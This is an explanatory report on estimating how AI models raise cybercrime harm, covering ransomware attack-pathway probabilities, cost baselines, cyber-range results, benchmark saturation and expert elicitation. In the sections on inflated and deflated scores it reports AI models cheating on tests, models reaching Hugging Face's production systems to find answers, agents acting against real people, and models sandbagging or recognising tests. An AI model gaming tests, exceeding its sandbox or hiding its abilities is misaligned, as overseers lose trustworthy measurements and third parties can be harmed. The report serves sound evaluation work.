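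Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two routes and needs only one to work, the chance of success is:

**P(either) = 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)**

The formula subtracts the chance that both routes fail from 1. In the ransomware pathway, the gang breaks in only through software flaws, with a 60% chance of success. Suppose it could also try phishing, with an invented 40% chance of success. The chance of getting in would rise to 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%, and the chance of reaching encryption would rise from 6.4% to 8.1%. A model that omitted phishing would miss about a fifth of the successful attacks.

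A model that omits phishing would also miss any effect of AI on it. If AI help raised phishing's chance of success from 40% to 80%, the true chance of encryption would be 9.8%, but the model would still give 6.4%. Anterola and colleagues make the same criticism of models that allow only one way past each obstacle, and treat their results as a lower bound wherever attackers have substitutes.

The formula assumes that the routes fail independently. If one alert security team tends to block both, the true chance of getting in is between 60% and 76%. For attackers who have time for only one route, SaferAI's method averages the routes' chances of success, weighted by how often attackers choose each. The result therefore depends on how well attackers choose, which is part of how they adapt.

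Steps that look necessary may also prove optional. The ransomware pathway assumes double extortion, in which the gang both encrypts files and steals copies that it threatens to publish. A gang that fails to copy the files can still demand money to unlock them. Counting those attacks as successes would raise the chance of encryption from 6.4% to 8.4%. Attackers can also skip encryption. Murray and colleagues note that the ransomware group Cl0p, once known for doing both, increasingly just steals data.

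### Where the baseline figures come from

The baseline figures come from police and government reports, security companies, news coverage and specialists' judgement. These sources contain little about failed attacks, because attackers rarely publicise them and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Many victims don't report even those, to protect their reputations. As a result, nobody has good data on how often each step succeeds against a given kind of defence, although those success rates are needed for the multiplication.

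The estimate of ten gangs is an example of how the team fills such gaps. The team starts with about 700 affiliates, criminals who rent ransomware from larger groups, and assumes that about 200 are ten-person teams. It then assumes that 40% of those teams attack firms of the right size, that 40% of the teams attacking such firms use double extortion, and that 29% of the teams left after that get in through software flaws. Sources for the double-extortion figure differ, and some report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though not every such case also involves encryption. Using 90% instead of 40% would more than double the number of gangs. The team gives a range of 1 to 40 gangs.

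The estimate of the number of attempts is weaker still. Public counts often seem to include every scan or phishing email. One total for 2022, 493 million ransomware attempts, would mean hundreds of attempts a day by each criminal. The team instead calculated the number in three ways, getting 150 attempts a year from the time an attack takes, 350 from the record of successful attacks, and 400 from the income a gang needs. It settled on 200.

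The last two calculations assume that about 10% of attempts succeed. If the real rate were 5%, the same record of successes would imply 700 attempts instead of 350, so the estimates of attempts and success rate are not independent. Records give some support to the number of successful attacks, but how that number splits into attempts and success rate is largely guesswork. The split matters when estimating the effect of AI, because AI could in principle raise a 5% success rate twentyfold but could at most double a 50% rate.

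Even the product of the table's figures, about 13 victims per gang a year, is hard to confirm. The group LockBit had more than 2,500 victims over four years and about 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims per affiliate a year. A ten-person gang probably has more victims than a typical affiliate, but this comparison gives no strong reason to trust the figure of 13.

Baselines also go out of date. The average payment to LockBit's affiliates fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after police disrupted the group. Using the newest data would help, but recent crime figures include attacks in which criminals already used AI. The team mostly used data from before AI was common among attackers, so its baseline is closer to a world without AI but further from present conditions.

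Specialist review can catch some errors. In one experiment, the SaferAI team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and it doesn't show that the nine unaltered probabilities were accurate.

### Why $16.6 billion and $500 billion can both be right

A baseline can also start from the total cost of cybercrime. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates the worldwide cost at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

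The FBI's figure counts losses that victims, most of them American, chose to report. Only about 256,000 of nearly 860,000 complaints involved a financial loss. A former head of the FBI's complaint centre estimated that 10% to 12% of victims file a complaint, and British estimates are similar. The figure also mostly excludes the cost of repairing systems and preventing attacks.

Lukosiute and colleagues built their figure from a survey of about 10,000 American adults for individuals' losses, a British government survey of 2,180 businesses for the costs of attacks on organisations, and market research for spending on security. The table uses their numbers to show the steps from one total to the other.

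| What the figure includes | Running total per year |
|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | $16.6 billion |
| The same losses scaled to the world economy (× 3.8) | $63 billion |
| All direct losses implied by the surveys | $275 billion |
| Plus organisations' costs of responding to attacks | $400 billion |
| Plus other spending on defence | $500 billion |

Most of the difference between $63 billion and $275 billion is unreported crime. The two figures imply that victims report about 23% of the money they lose, roughly twice the share of victims who file a complaint. That is plausible if people with large losses are more likely to report them.

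Despite this agreement, the $500 billion figure is imprecise. To estimate the cost to organisations, the researchers multiplied the average cost of a British firm's worst incident by three to cover the year's other incidents, then scaled the result to the British economy and to the world. The factor of three is their own judgement. Their estimate of about $200 billion for organisations would fall to about $60 billion if the worst incident were the only costly one, and would exceed $1 trillion if each of the roughly 20 attacks in a year were as costly as the worst. The survey's cost data also covered fewer than 80 large businesses, so including or missing one very large victim could change the average.

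Other estimates of scam losses alone are close to or above Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion total. UNICRI (2026), a United Nations crime research institute, cites more than $442 billion. Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz (2026), in *‘What a fool I was’*, report estimates above $500 billion, compared with $15.9 billion in reported scams. Lukosiute and colleagues attribute only about $200 billion of their total to individuals' direct losses. Replacing that with $442 billion would raise the total to about $740 billion, which is still within their range.

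For a release decision, the width of that range matters more than its midpoint. If AI help raised cybercrime costs by 1%, the added harm would be $1 billion a year at the bottom of the range and $10 billion at the top. An estimator should also not assume that defence spending grows automatically with attacks. If every attack's yearly cost rose by 20%, the $400 billion of losses and response costs would grow by $80 billion. The total increase would be $100 billion only if firms also spent 20% more on defence.

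The total is also of little use for estimating the harm from any single pathway. Anterola and colleagues divided $500 billion among ten pathways so that the parts would add up. The parts are therefore assumptions about how the total is distributed, and their sum cannot be used to check it. SaferAI instead built its estimates up from individual gangs, but its nine pathways are samples and do not add up to all cybercrime.

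### Biology has almost no baseline

Anterola and colleagues also applied the expected-harm formula to biological weapons but declined to give a number. They distinguish informational barriers from physical ones, such as obtaining materials, and from practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from text. Language models help most with information, so the other barriers remain bottlenecks. Those may not last, because laboratory automation could reduce the need for practical skill.

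The larger difficulty is that sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare in modern times for anyone to observe how often they happen, how likely they are to succeed or how much harm they typically do. Someone estimating harm from ransomware can at least check a guess against police records and surveys. For biological attacks, specialists have to judge how a hypothetical attacker would have done, and they have no records to check their judgments against.

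The absence of attacks sets an upper limit on their frequency, as Murray and colleagues point out, but the limit is loose. Thirty years without an attack is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a yearly chance of up to about 10%, but also with a chance of 0.001%. For an attack that would kill a million people, those chances correspond to 100,000 and 10 expected deaths a year. The limit also applies only if the future resembles those thirty years, and AI puts that assumption in doubt.

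Anterola and colleagues concluded that a numerical estimate would need expert estimates for each stage, especially the physical ones, and a capability test that covers the whole process, can still distinguish between stronger models and is widely accepted by companies, neither of which exists yet. Other researchers have been more willing to put numbers on biological risk. Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that estimates how much the chance of a deliberately caused epidemic would rise if a trial found that AI had a given effect on novices. A developer can use such estimates to see in advance which trial results would be alarming, but the starting probability is still a judgement that nobody can compare with past attacks.

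Extreme cyberattacks have the same problem. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 study of a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly 10,000 times the disruption caused by any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The $500 billion baseline is the combined cost of ordinary crime, so an estimator who multiplies it by an AI effect will learn almost nothing about the chance of such a blackout.

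## Choose a test and read its score

An attack pathway lists the steps of an attack and a baseline chance of success for each. To judge how a new AI model would change those chances, the estimator needs a *risk indicator*, a measurement (usually a capability score) that serves as evidence for a number in the harm model. A badly chosen indicator can stay the same while the danger grows, or rise for reasons unrelated to real attacks.

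### Three criteria, applied to four tests

Murray and colleagues set three criteria for an indicator. It should be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum and the scores still distinguish stronger models from each other. People other than its makers should have reproduced its results. It should measure something attackers have to do. Anterola and colleagues applied these criteria to several hacking tests in July 2026. The table gives their assessment of four, with the CyberGym entry corrected using figures collected by Epoch AI.

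| Test | Task | Unsaturated? | Reproduced by others? | Relevance to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 professional-level puzzles in which the model breaks into a small system to find a hidden string | No, about 93% | Yes, by several companies | Partial: separate skills, not a linked attack |
| BountyBench | Real flaws for which firms have paid rewards | Yes, at most 5 of 47 on the first try | Yes, in SaferAI's hacking study | Moderate: one stage |
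| CyberGym | Crash programs by using 1,507 known flaws | No, essentially saturated | Partly | High: real flaws, but the model gets a description of each |
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Yes, best average 22 steps | Not yet; AISI has run it on many models | High: many linked steps |

Anterola and colleagues chose The Last Ones as their main indicator and BountyBench as a secondary one. They also kept CyberGym as a candidate because their source gave an outdated top score of about 20%. Epoch AI had already recorded 74% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and judged that Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the test. An estimator should therefore look up current scores before relying on those in a published assessment, including the BountyBench figure above.

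Scores on a test can also level off well below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw. The makers of ExploitGym, another benchmark, estimated that only 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow the full break-in that the test requires. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. If the highest achievable score is about 65%, the model has already reached roughly two-thirds of it.

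The criteria also conflict. Outsiders can easily reproduce results on a public test, but developers can train on it and models can find its answers online. A private range avoids much of this, but everyone then depends on the institute that runs it.

### How fast the tests wear out

Cybench uses puzzles that were recent in 2024, and it lasted little more than two years at most before Mythos Preview came close to the maximum score in April 2026. ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known browser flaw into a working attack, lasted months. Epoch AI listed it among the new, unsaturated tests in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%.

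Saturated benchmarks hide differences that matter to a harm estimate. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview looked much alike partly because many of the benchmarks first used to compare them were nearly saturated. Newer tests showed a gap in exploit development, where Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had also used a weaker, unreleased version of Mythos Preview, so an estimator has to record the exact version as well as the model's name.

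Commercial testers have run into the same problem. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026), David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said his company's agents, given extra training and human expertise, had passed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thought the field was still far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

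### Results on the ranges

The Last Ones comes closer to that than a set of puzzles does. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the simulated network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to find weaknesses, steal passwords and move between machines to steal data from a protected database.

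The table combines the results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* with those that Anterola and colleagues collected. The last column shows which completion rates are statistically compatible with each result.

| Model | Released | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
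| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | April 2026 | – | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

Average steps and full completions measure different things. Opus 4.6 got halfway through on average but never finished, and partial progress would be useless to many attackers. But its average was an early sign that full completions might be near.

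A real attack also depends on steps that the range doesn't cover, so a completion rate isn't the chance that the attack succeeds. In the ransomware pathway, the gang first had to break in (60%) and afterwards had to encrypt the files (80%) and get the firm to pay (30%). Multiplying Mythos Preview's 60% completion rate by those three figures gives about 9%, without accounting for any defender.

For late-2026 models, the most important results come from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2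 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour run in the headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's best and cost $50.

AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay difficult for some time. AISI also saw both models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. A model that can do this might find pathways missing from an estimator's list.

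The security company Irregular found a similar jump with different tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios, rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On challenges involving real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% in the "Easy" group and from 17% to 39% in the "Hard" group. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy, so difficulty labels based on human judgement may not predict a model's success well.

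Models with downloadable weights are also advancing. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares a Chinese open-weight model with Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. The two models performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

### Fix the computing budget, then ask what attackers would spend

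A model's score depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study that introduced The Last Ones, found that each tenfold increase in tokens improves performance by roughly the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the researchers saw no plateau.

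A model that never finishes a task with 10 million tokens might finish it with 100 million. If one company tests with the smaller budget and another with the larger, they can get different scores even for identical models. Anterola and colleagues fix the budget at 100 million tokens per run. They also fix the harness, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of its work.

A fixed budget makes scores comparable, but criminals can spend more. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, so a gang hoping for a $100,000 ransom could buy more than 1,000 runs for that sum. A harm estimate therefore needs a second score, measured at the largest budget the attackers in the pathway would plausibly pay for. The two scores can differ widely. In its set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time.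 Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer calculate the trend.

The same token budget also costs different amounts with different models. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, the same 100 million tokens cost an estimated $1.19, so $85 would buy about 70 runs. The extra runs would help only if the model sometimes got past the step where it usually stalls.

Testers must also choose how to count successes. AISI reports the share of attempts in which a model completed a range. OpenAI reports whether a model solved each of its own ranges at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 10% chance on each independent attempt would pass OpenAI's test 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). Either rule is acceptable, but using 81% in the harm formula as the chance per attempt would overstate that chance eightfold. The "at least once" rule also ignores failed attempts, although a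 failed attack on a real network may alert its owner.

### What two completions in ten can tell you

GPT-5.5's first result was 2 completions in 10 runs, a success rate of 20%, but ten runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. Anterola and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. Here, the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 56%. If the true rate were 2.5%, two or more completions in ten runs would happen only about one time in 40, and if it were 56%, two or fewer would be equally unusual.

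The top of that range is 22 times the bottom. If expected harm rose in proportion to the completion rate, the test alone would leave the harm estimate uncertain by the same factor. With 20 completions in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 13–29%.

Small samples also make rankings unreliable. Out of 20 runs in total, the later version of Mythos Preview completed six and GPT-5.5 completed two. If the models were equally capable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in six. Other tests suggest that Mythos Preview was stronger, but these runs are too few to establish it.

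Twelve successes in 12 runs on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. More importantly, that range covers only the variation between runs on that one network. To estimate the share of real companies GPT-6.2 Astra could defeat, testers need many different networks. Repeating the test a thousand times on Zero Energy would only show very precisely how often the model defeats that network.

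### A trigger that one success always sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose that a model should trigger stronger safeguards when the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval on The Last Ones is above zero. This rule amounts to requiring at least one completion. A model with a true completion rate of zero would never complete the range, so a single completion always puts the lower end above zero. The lower end is 0.25% for one success in ten runs and 0.0025% for one in a thousand. The decision can therefore still depend on one lucky run, which they added the interval to prevent.

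That may still be a reasonable rule for a cautious regulator, but its strictness then depends on the number of runs.

| True completion rate | Chance of triggering in 10 runs | Chance of triggering in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

A developer could avoid the trigger by testing less. Anterola and colleagues would prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance. This step is essential, but they do not propose a number.

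The interval would affect whether the rule is triggered if the cut-off were above zero. With a cut-off of 5%, a model would need three completions in ten to trigger the rule, so GPT-5.5's first result would not have done so. Anterola and colleagues avoid percentages because they are easier to dispute, but a developer could derive a percentage cut-off from a harm model, as Koessler and colleagues recommend.

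A rule could also treat a model as unsafe until shown otherwise, by requiring the upper end of the interval to be below the cut-off. Ten failures in ten runs would then not clear a model, since they are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31%. A model would have to fail 72 times in a row to bring the upper end below 5%. At $85 a run, that would cost about $6,100 in computing, which is little for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model.

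The yes-or-no boundary is also less useful now. It separated the models of April 2026 from their predecessors, but it cannot separate GPT-5.5 from a model that defeats a hardened network every time. Anterola and colleagues propose higher levels, for finding unknown flaws and for attacking hardened targets without human help. Zero Energy provides evidence about the second level, and decisions about new models now depend mostly on levels like these.

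### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team that responds to them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test therefore cannot show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do real damage. A setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

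Defenders can greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases on undefended networks, but in 0% to 55% when AI agents defended them. On a simulated military network, the defending agent kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. On a company network, it only slowed the attacker, which took three times as long and captured 45% fewer machines. The defenders ran on models from early 2026 and had no special preparation, so these figures don't predict how current models would perform against each other.

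*AgentCyberRange* (2026) likewise found that agents left warning signals when they met defences, and that results varied greatly from run to run. How much to discount a score from an undefended test depends on the pathway. A small firm with nobody monitoring its network resembles The Last Ones much more than a bank does.

Some omissions make a range harder to attack than a real network. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. The model has less to search, but it also has fewer ways in and no users to trick into handing over a password.

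### Why a score can be too high

*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes a test's answers, or material close to them. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that hacking benchmarks are especially prone to it, because people publish fixes and detailed explanations for old flaws. A newer model may score higher because it was trained on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Contamination may explain part of that 61-point drop, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't measure contamination alone.

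Hints have a similar effect. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of recently published flaws when it had their descriptions and 7% when it did not. A score obtained with descriptions applies to attackers who exploit published flaws, but not to attackers who must find their own.

Models also cheat. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with clear rules, and all five tried to get around them, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The rate ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. If one completion can trigger a rule, a single undetected cheat would be enough to trigger it, so testers need to read the record of every successful run. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest planting secret values where an honest solver would never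 look, and discarding the score if one appears in a model's answer.

In hacking tests, cheating can be evidence of danger. A model that breaks out of its test environment to steal the answers has shown hacking ability, even though it has not completed the task. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for secret information that would help them cheat. Siddik treats the companies' accounts as preliminary. An estimator should remove such a run from the completion rate and record it separately as evidence about attacks on real systems.

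### Why a score can be too low

Testers may fail to bring out what a model can do, a problem known as weak *elicitation*. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that a cheap harness, the software around a model, then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. The first ranking had therefore measured models and harness together, and attackers can improve a harness without waiting for a better model. AISI likewise says that results from its simple harness understate what models can do, and Thesis9 quotes AISI describing the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

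Safety precautions can lower scores too. AISI used to give some agents internet access because real attackers have it. In August 2026 it reported that agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI describes pausing its riskiest tests, tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. Zero Energy ran with no internet access, which was prudent, but a criminal's copy of the model could look up documentation and download tools.

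A model that recognises a test might lower its score by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or raise it by looking for the answers. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that on a benchmark of difficult web searches, agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognise that they were being tested and searched for the benchmark itself. The benchmark didn't test hacking, and the result doesn't show how often models hide their abilities in hacking tests. Testers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises the test and compare its results on disguised versions of the same task, but a low score from a model that knows it is being tested is weak evidence of safety.

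### The stages that biological tests miss

For biological weapons, the largest gap is in relevance. Current tests mostly cover stages a model can carry out in text or on a computer, such as answering expert questions, planning experiments and doing some design work. They leave out obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work, recovering when an experiment fails, producing a usable quantity and releasing it. Trials with volunteers can fill part of this gap by measuring some harmless laboratory work.

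An estimator should use a biological score only for the stages the test covers. They can't infer from a planning score that the later stages are as difficult as before, because the same model might also help a novice work out why an experiment failed.

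## Ask experts what a score implies for attacks

No test measures how often a ransomware gang would succeed with a particular model's help, so someone has to infer it from the model's score. The usual method is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities and ranges from specialists. The specialists learn which benchmark tasks the model can complete, then estimate each number in the attack pathway for an attacker who has that model.

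### The Cybench pilot

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried the method on one step of an attack. In the scenario, criminals use targeted phishing to get into a large American company and then have to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had estimated a 25% chance of success at the malware step without AI. The experts estimated how AI help would change that chance.

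The researchers based the capability score on the hacking puzzles in Cybench, which records how long the fastest human team took on each one, giving a rough ranking by difficulty. They picked five puzzles, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed if this was the hardest puzzle their model could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about the puzzle and answer, five minutes to discuss it in a group, and two and a half minutes to revise. The experts assumed that the criminals had full use of the model, so their answers leave out the effect of safeguards.

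With late-2024 models, such as OpenAI's o1, the experts put the chance of success at 30–35%. With a model that could solve the hardest puzzles, they put it at 40–65%, which would multiply the number of successful attacks by 1.6 to 2.6 if nothing else in the attack changed. The higher range was hypothetical in early 2025, but it is the relevant one for the leading 2026 models, which solve nearly all of Cybench.

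Very few people produced these figures. The researchers invited 20 experts and nine attended. Two left halfway through, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question, so only five people's answers cover all five puzzles.

The experts worked in two separate groups, which came to different conclusions. The table averages their revised answers for the first three puzzles.

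| Fastest human time on the hardest puzzle the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |

On the fourth puzzle, which took the fastest team about four hours, Group A's average jumped to 58%. Its members reasoned that many gangs have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve such problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy, because real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. Its members also thought few criminals know how to get good work out of a model.

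More puzzles would not settle this disagreement, because the groups differed over what solving a puzzle proves. Murray and colleagues recommend more direct evidence, such as trials that compare people with and without a model. The split also shows that discussion within a single group can hide disagreement among experts. If the researchers had convened only Group B, they would have reported a small effect and a narrow range.

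The answers also cast doubt on using human solving time to rank the puzzles. The third puzzle took people three times as long as the second, yet no one in Group A raised their estimate for it and two people lowered theirs. One of those two considered it more tedious than creative. The order of the questions may also have affected the estimates, since some participants said that seeing the puzzles from easiest to hardest nudged them to raise their estimates each time.

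### Fifty estimates for one ransomware pathway

The pilot's participants kept asking how good the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the model solved the puzzle once or every time. The question had left these details out. In the later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues settle the last point by defining the "hardest task" as one that the model solves more than nine times out of ten. Under this definition, the model can also do everything easier and mostly fails at anything harder.

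A real model may solve a hard puzzle and fail an easier one, so someone has to choose a single task to represent its whole score. In the main hacking study, for instance, one puzzle represents the 55% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on Cybench.

That study applied the method to a complete pathway, ransomware against a small or medium-sized firm. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI capability, making 50 estimates. The factors included the number of gangs, the chance of passing particular steps and the damage per attack. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. Each expert therefore gave 200 numbers in each of two rounds, along with written reasons.

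The experts first answered alone. They then met online to discuss their answers, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments) ran the discussion and probed their reasoning. Afterwards, the experts revised their estimates alone. This procedure is called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree.

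The experts had to consider a different question for each factor. For the number of gangs, they considered whether AI would attract less skilled criminals. For the chance of passing a step, they considered which defences would still work however capable the model became. For damage, they considered how help throughout the attack might affect, for example, the size of the ransom.

SaferAI estimates that this process costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks for this one pathway. To save effort, the team did not ask experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Four steps in the baseline given earlier are at 85% or 90%: mapping the network, gathering files, keeping control of the malware and copying the files out. None of them can improve much individually, but if AI raised all four to 100%, successful attacks would increase by 71%, and a model that holds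 these steps fixed would leave out that increase.

### From a range to a distribution

To run a simulation, the team has to turn each expert's best guess and range into a probability distribution, which gives the relative likelihood of every possible value. It treats the best guess as the most likely value. For probabilities, it fits a beta distribution, a flexible curve that cannot go below 0 or above 1. For quantities such as the number of gangs, it uses a related curve called PERT, whose average is:

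**average = (minimum + 4 × best guess + maximum) / 6**

The curve's minimum and maximum usually lie outside the range the expert gives. If an expert is only 80% confident in a range, the curve has to extend beyond it so that 20% of the probability falls outside.

Expected harm depends on the average of the fitted curve, which can differ from the expert's best guess. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10 gangs and the curve runs from 1 to 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If the expert keeps the same best guess for a world with AI but is more certain, so that the curve runs from 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The modelled number of gangs would therefore drop by about a quarter, even though the expert did not expect AI to reduce it. Anyone checking an elicitation should compare the best guesses as well as the averages.

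The simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. Keeping each expert's answers together affects the estimate. Suppose one expert thinks AI would double both the number of attempts and the success rate, and another thinks it would change neither. The first expects four times the baseline harm and the second expects no change, for an average of 2.5 times. Averaging each factor across experts before multiplying would give 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times.

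### Where the nine experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no upper limit.

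A hacking benchmark measures technical skill, which bears directly on whether a gang can break into a network. It is much weaker evidence about how many people would take up extortion or how much a victim would pay, which is probably another reason the experts disagreed most about those numbers. Those numbers have a large effect on the total harm estimate. If one expert thinks AI would double the number of gangs and another thinks it would multiply it by ten, their estimates differ fivefold even if they agree on everything else.

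The experts' confidence did not reliably reflect how far their estimates were from the group's. The team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. An outlier may still be right, but the width of the final range depends partly on how confident each expert tends to be.

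Some answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline figure. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks. With only nine experts, a single mistake can shift the result, so before the final round it is worth checking such answers with the experts who gave them.

The estimates also depended on the benchmark. They rose more steeply across tasks from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, than across Cybench's puzzles. The experts may have found real flaws more convincing, or the five BountyBench tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty. Either way, two estimators who asked the same experts about the same attack could get different answers if they used different benchmarks.

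### Simulated experts

SaferAI's nine pathways require thousands of estimates, far more than the team could get from people, so it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. For each benchmark task, the model had to work out the steps needed to solve it, judge their difficulty, make a first estimate, consider how uncertain it was, and give a final answer. Human experts provided estimates only for the pathway covering ransomware attacks on smaller firms. For the other eight, the estimated effect of AI comes from the simulated experts, although one human specialist checked whether the values were plausible.

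On the pathway where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the team ran both sets of answers through the full model, the human experts' answers in some cases implied an increase in harm more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' answers did.

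A gap that size can arise without much disagreement about the attack itself. If the simulated experts estimated just two quantities 70% lower than the human experts did, their total would be 91% lower, even if the two groups agreed on every probability. Close agreement on probabilities therefore gives little assurance that the estimates of total harm will be close.

It is unclear which set is closer to the truth. Much like Group B in the pilot, the simulated experts doubted that a model that had mastered hacking puzzles would be as useful in a real attack. Murray and colleagues also found that their simulated experts gave similar answers when the team swapped one benchmark for another that measured similar skills. This is a useful check on consistency, but it would not detect estimates that were all too low.

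Other results give more reason for caution. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from a model that could do a harder task, even though the instructions specified that it could also do all the easier ones. They may have been reacting to how relevant each task was, or judging difficulty better than the team's ranking did. They also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, but one model played all five, so their estimates were not independent and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

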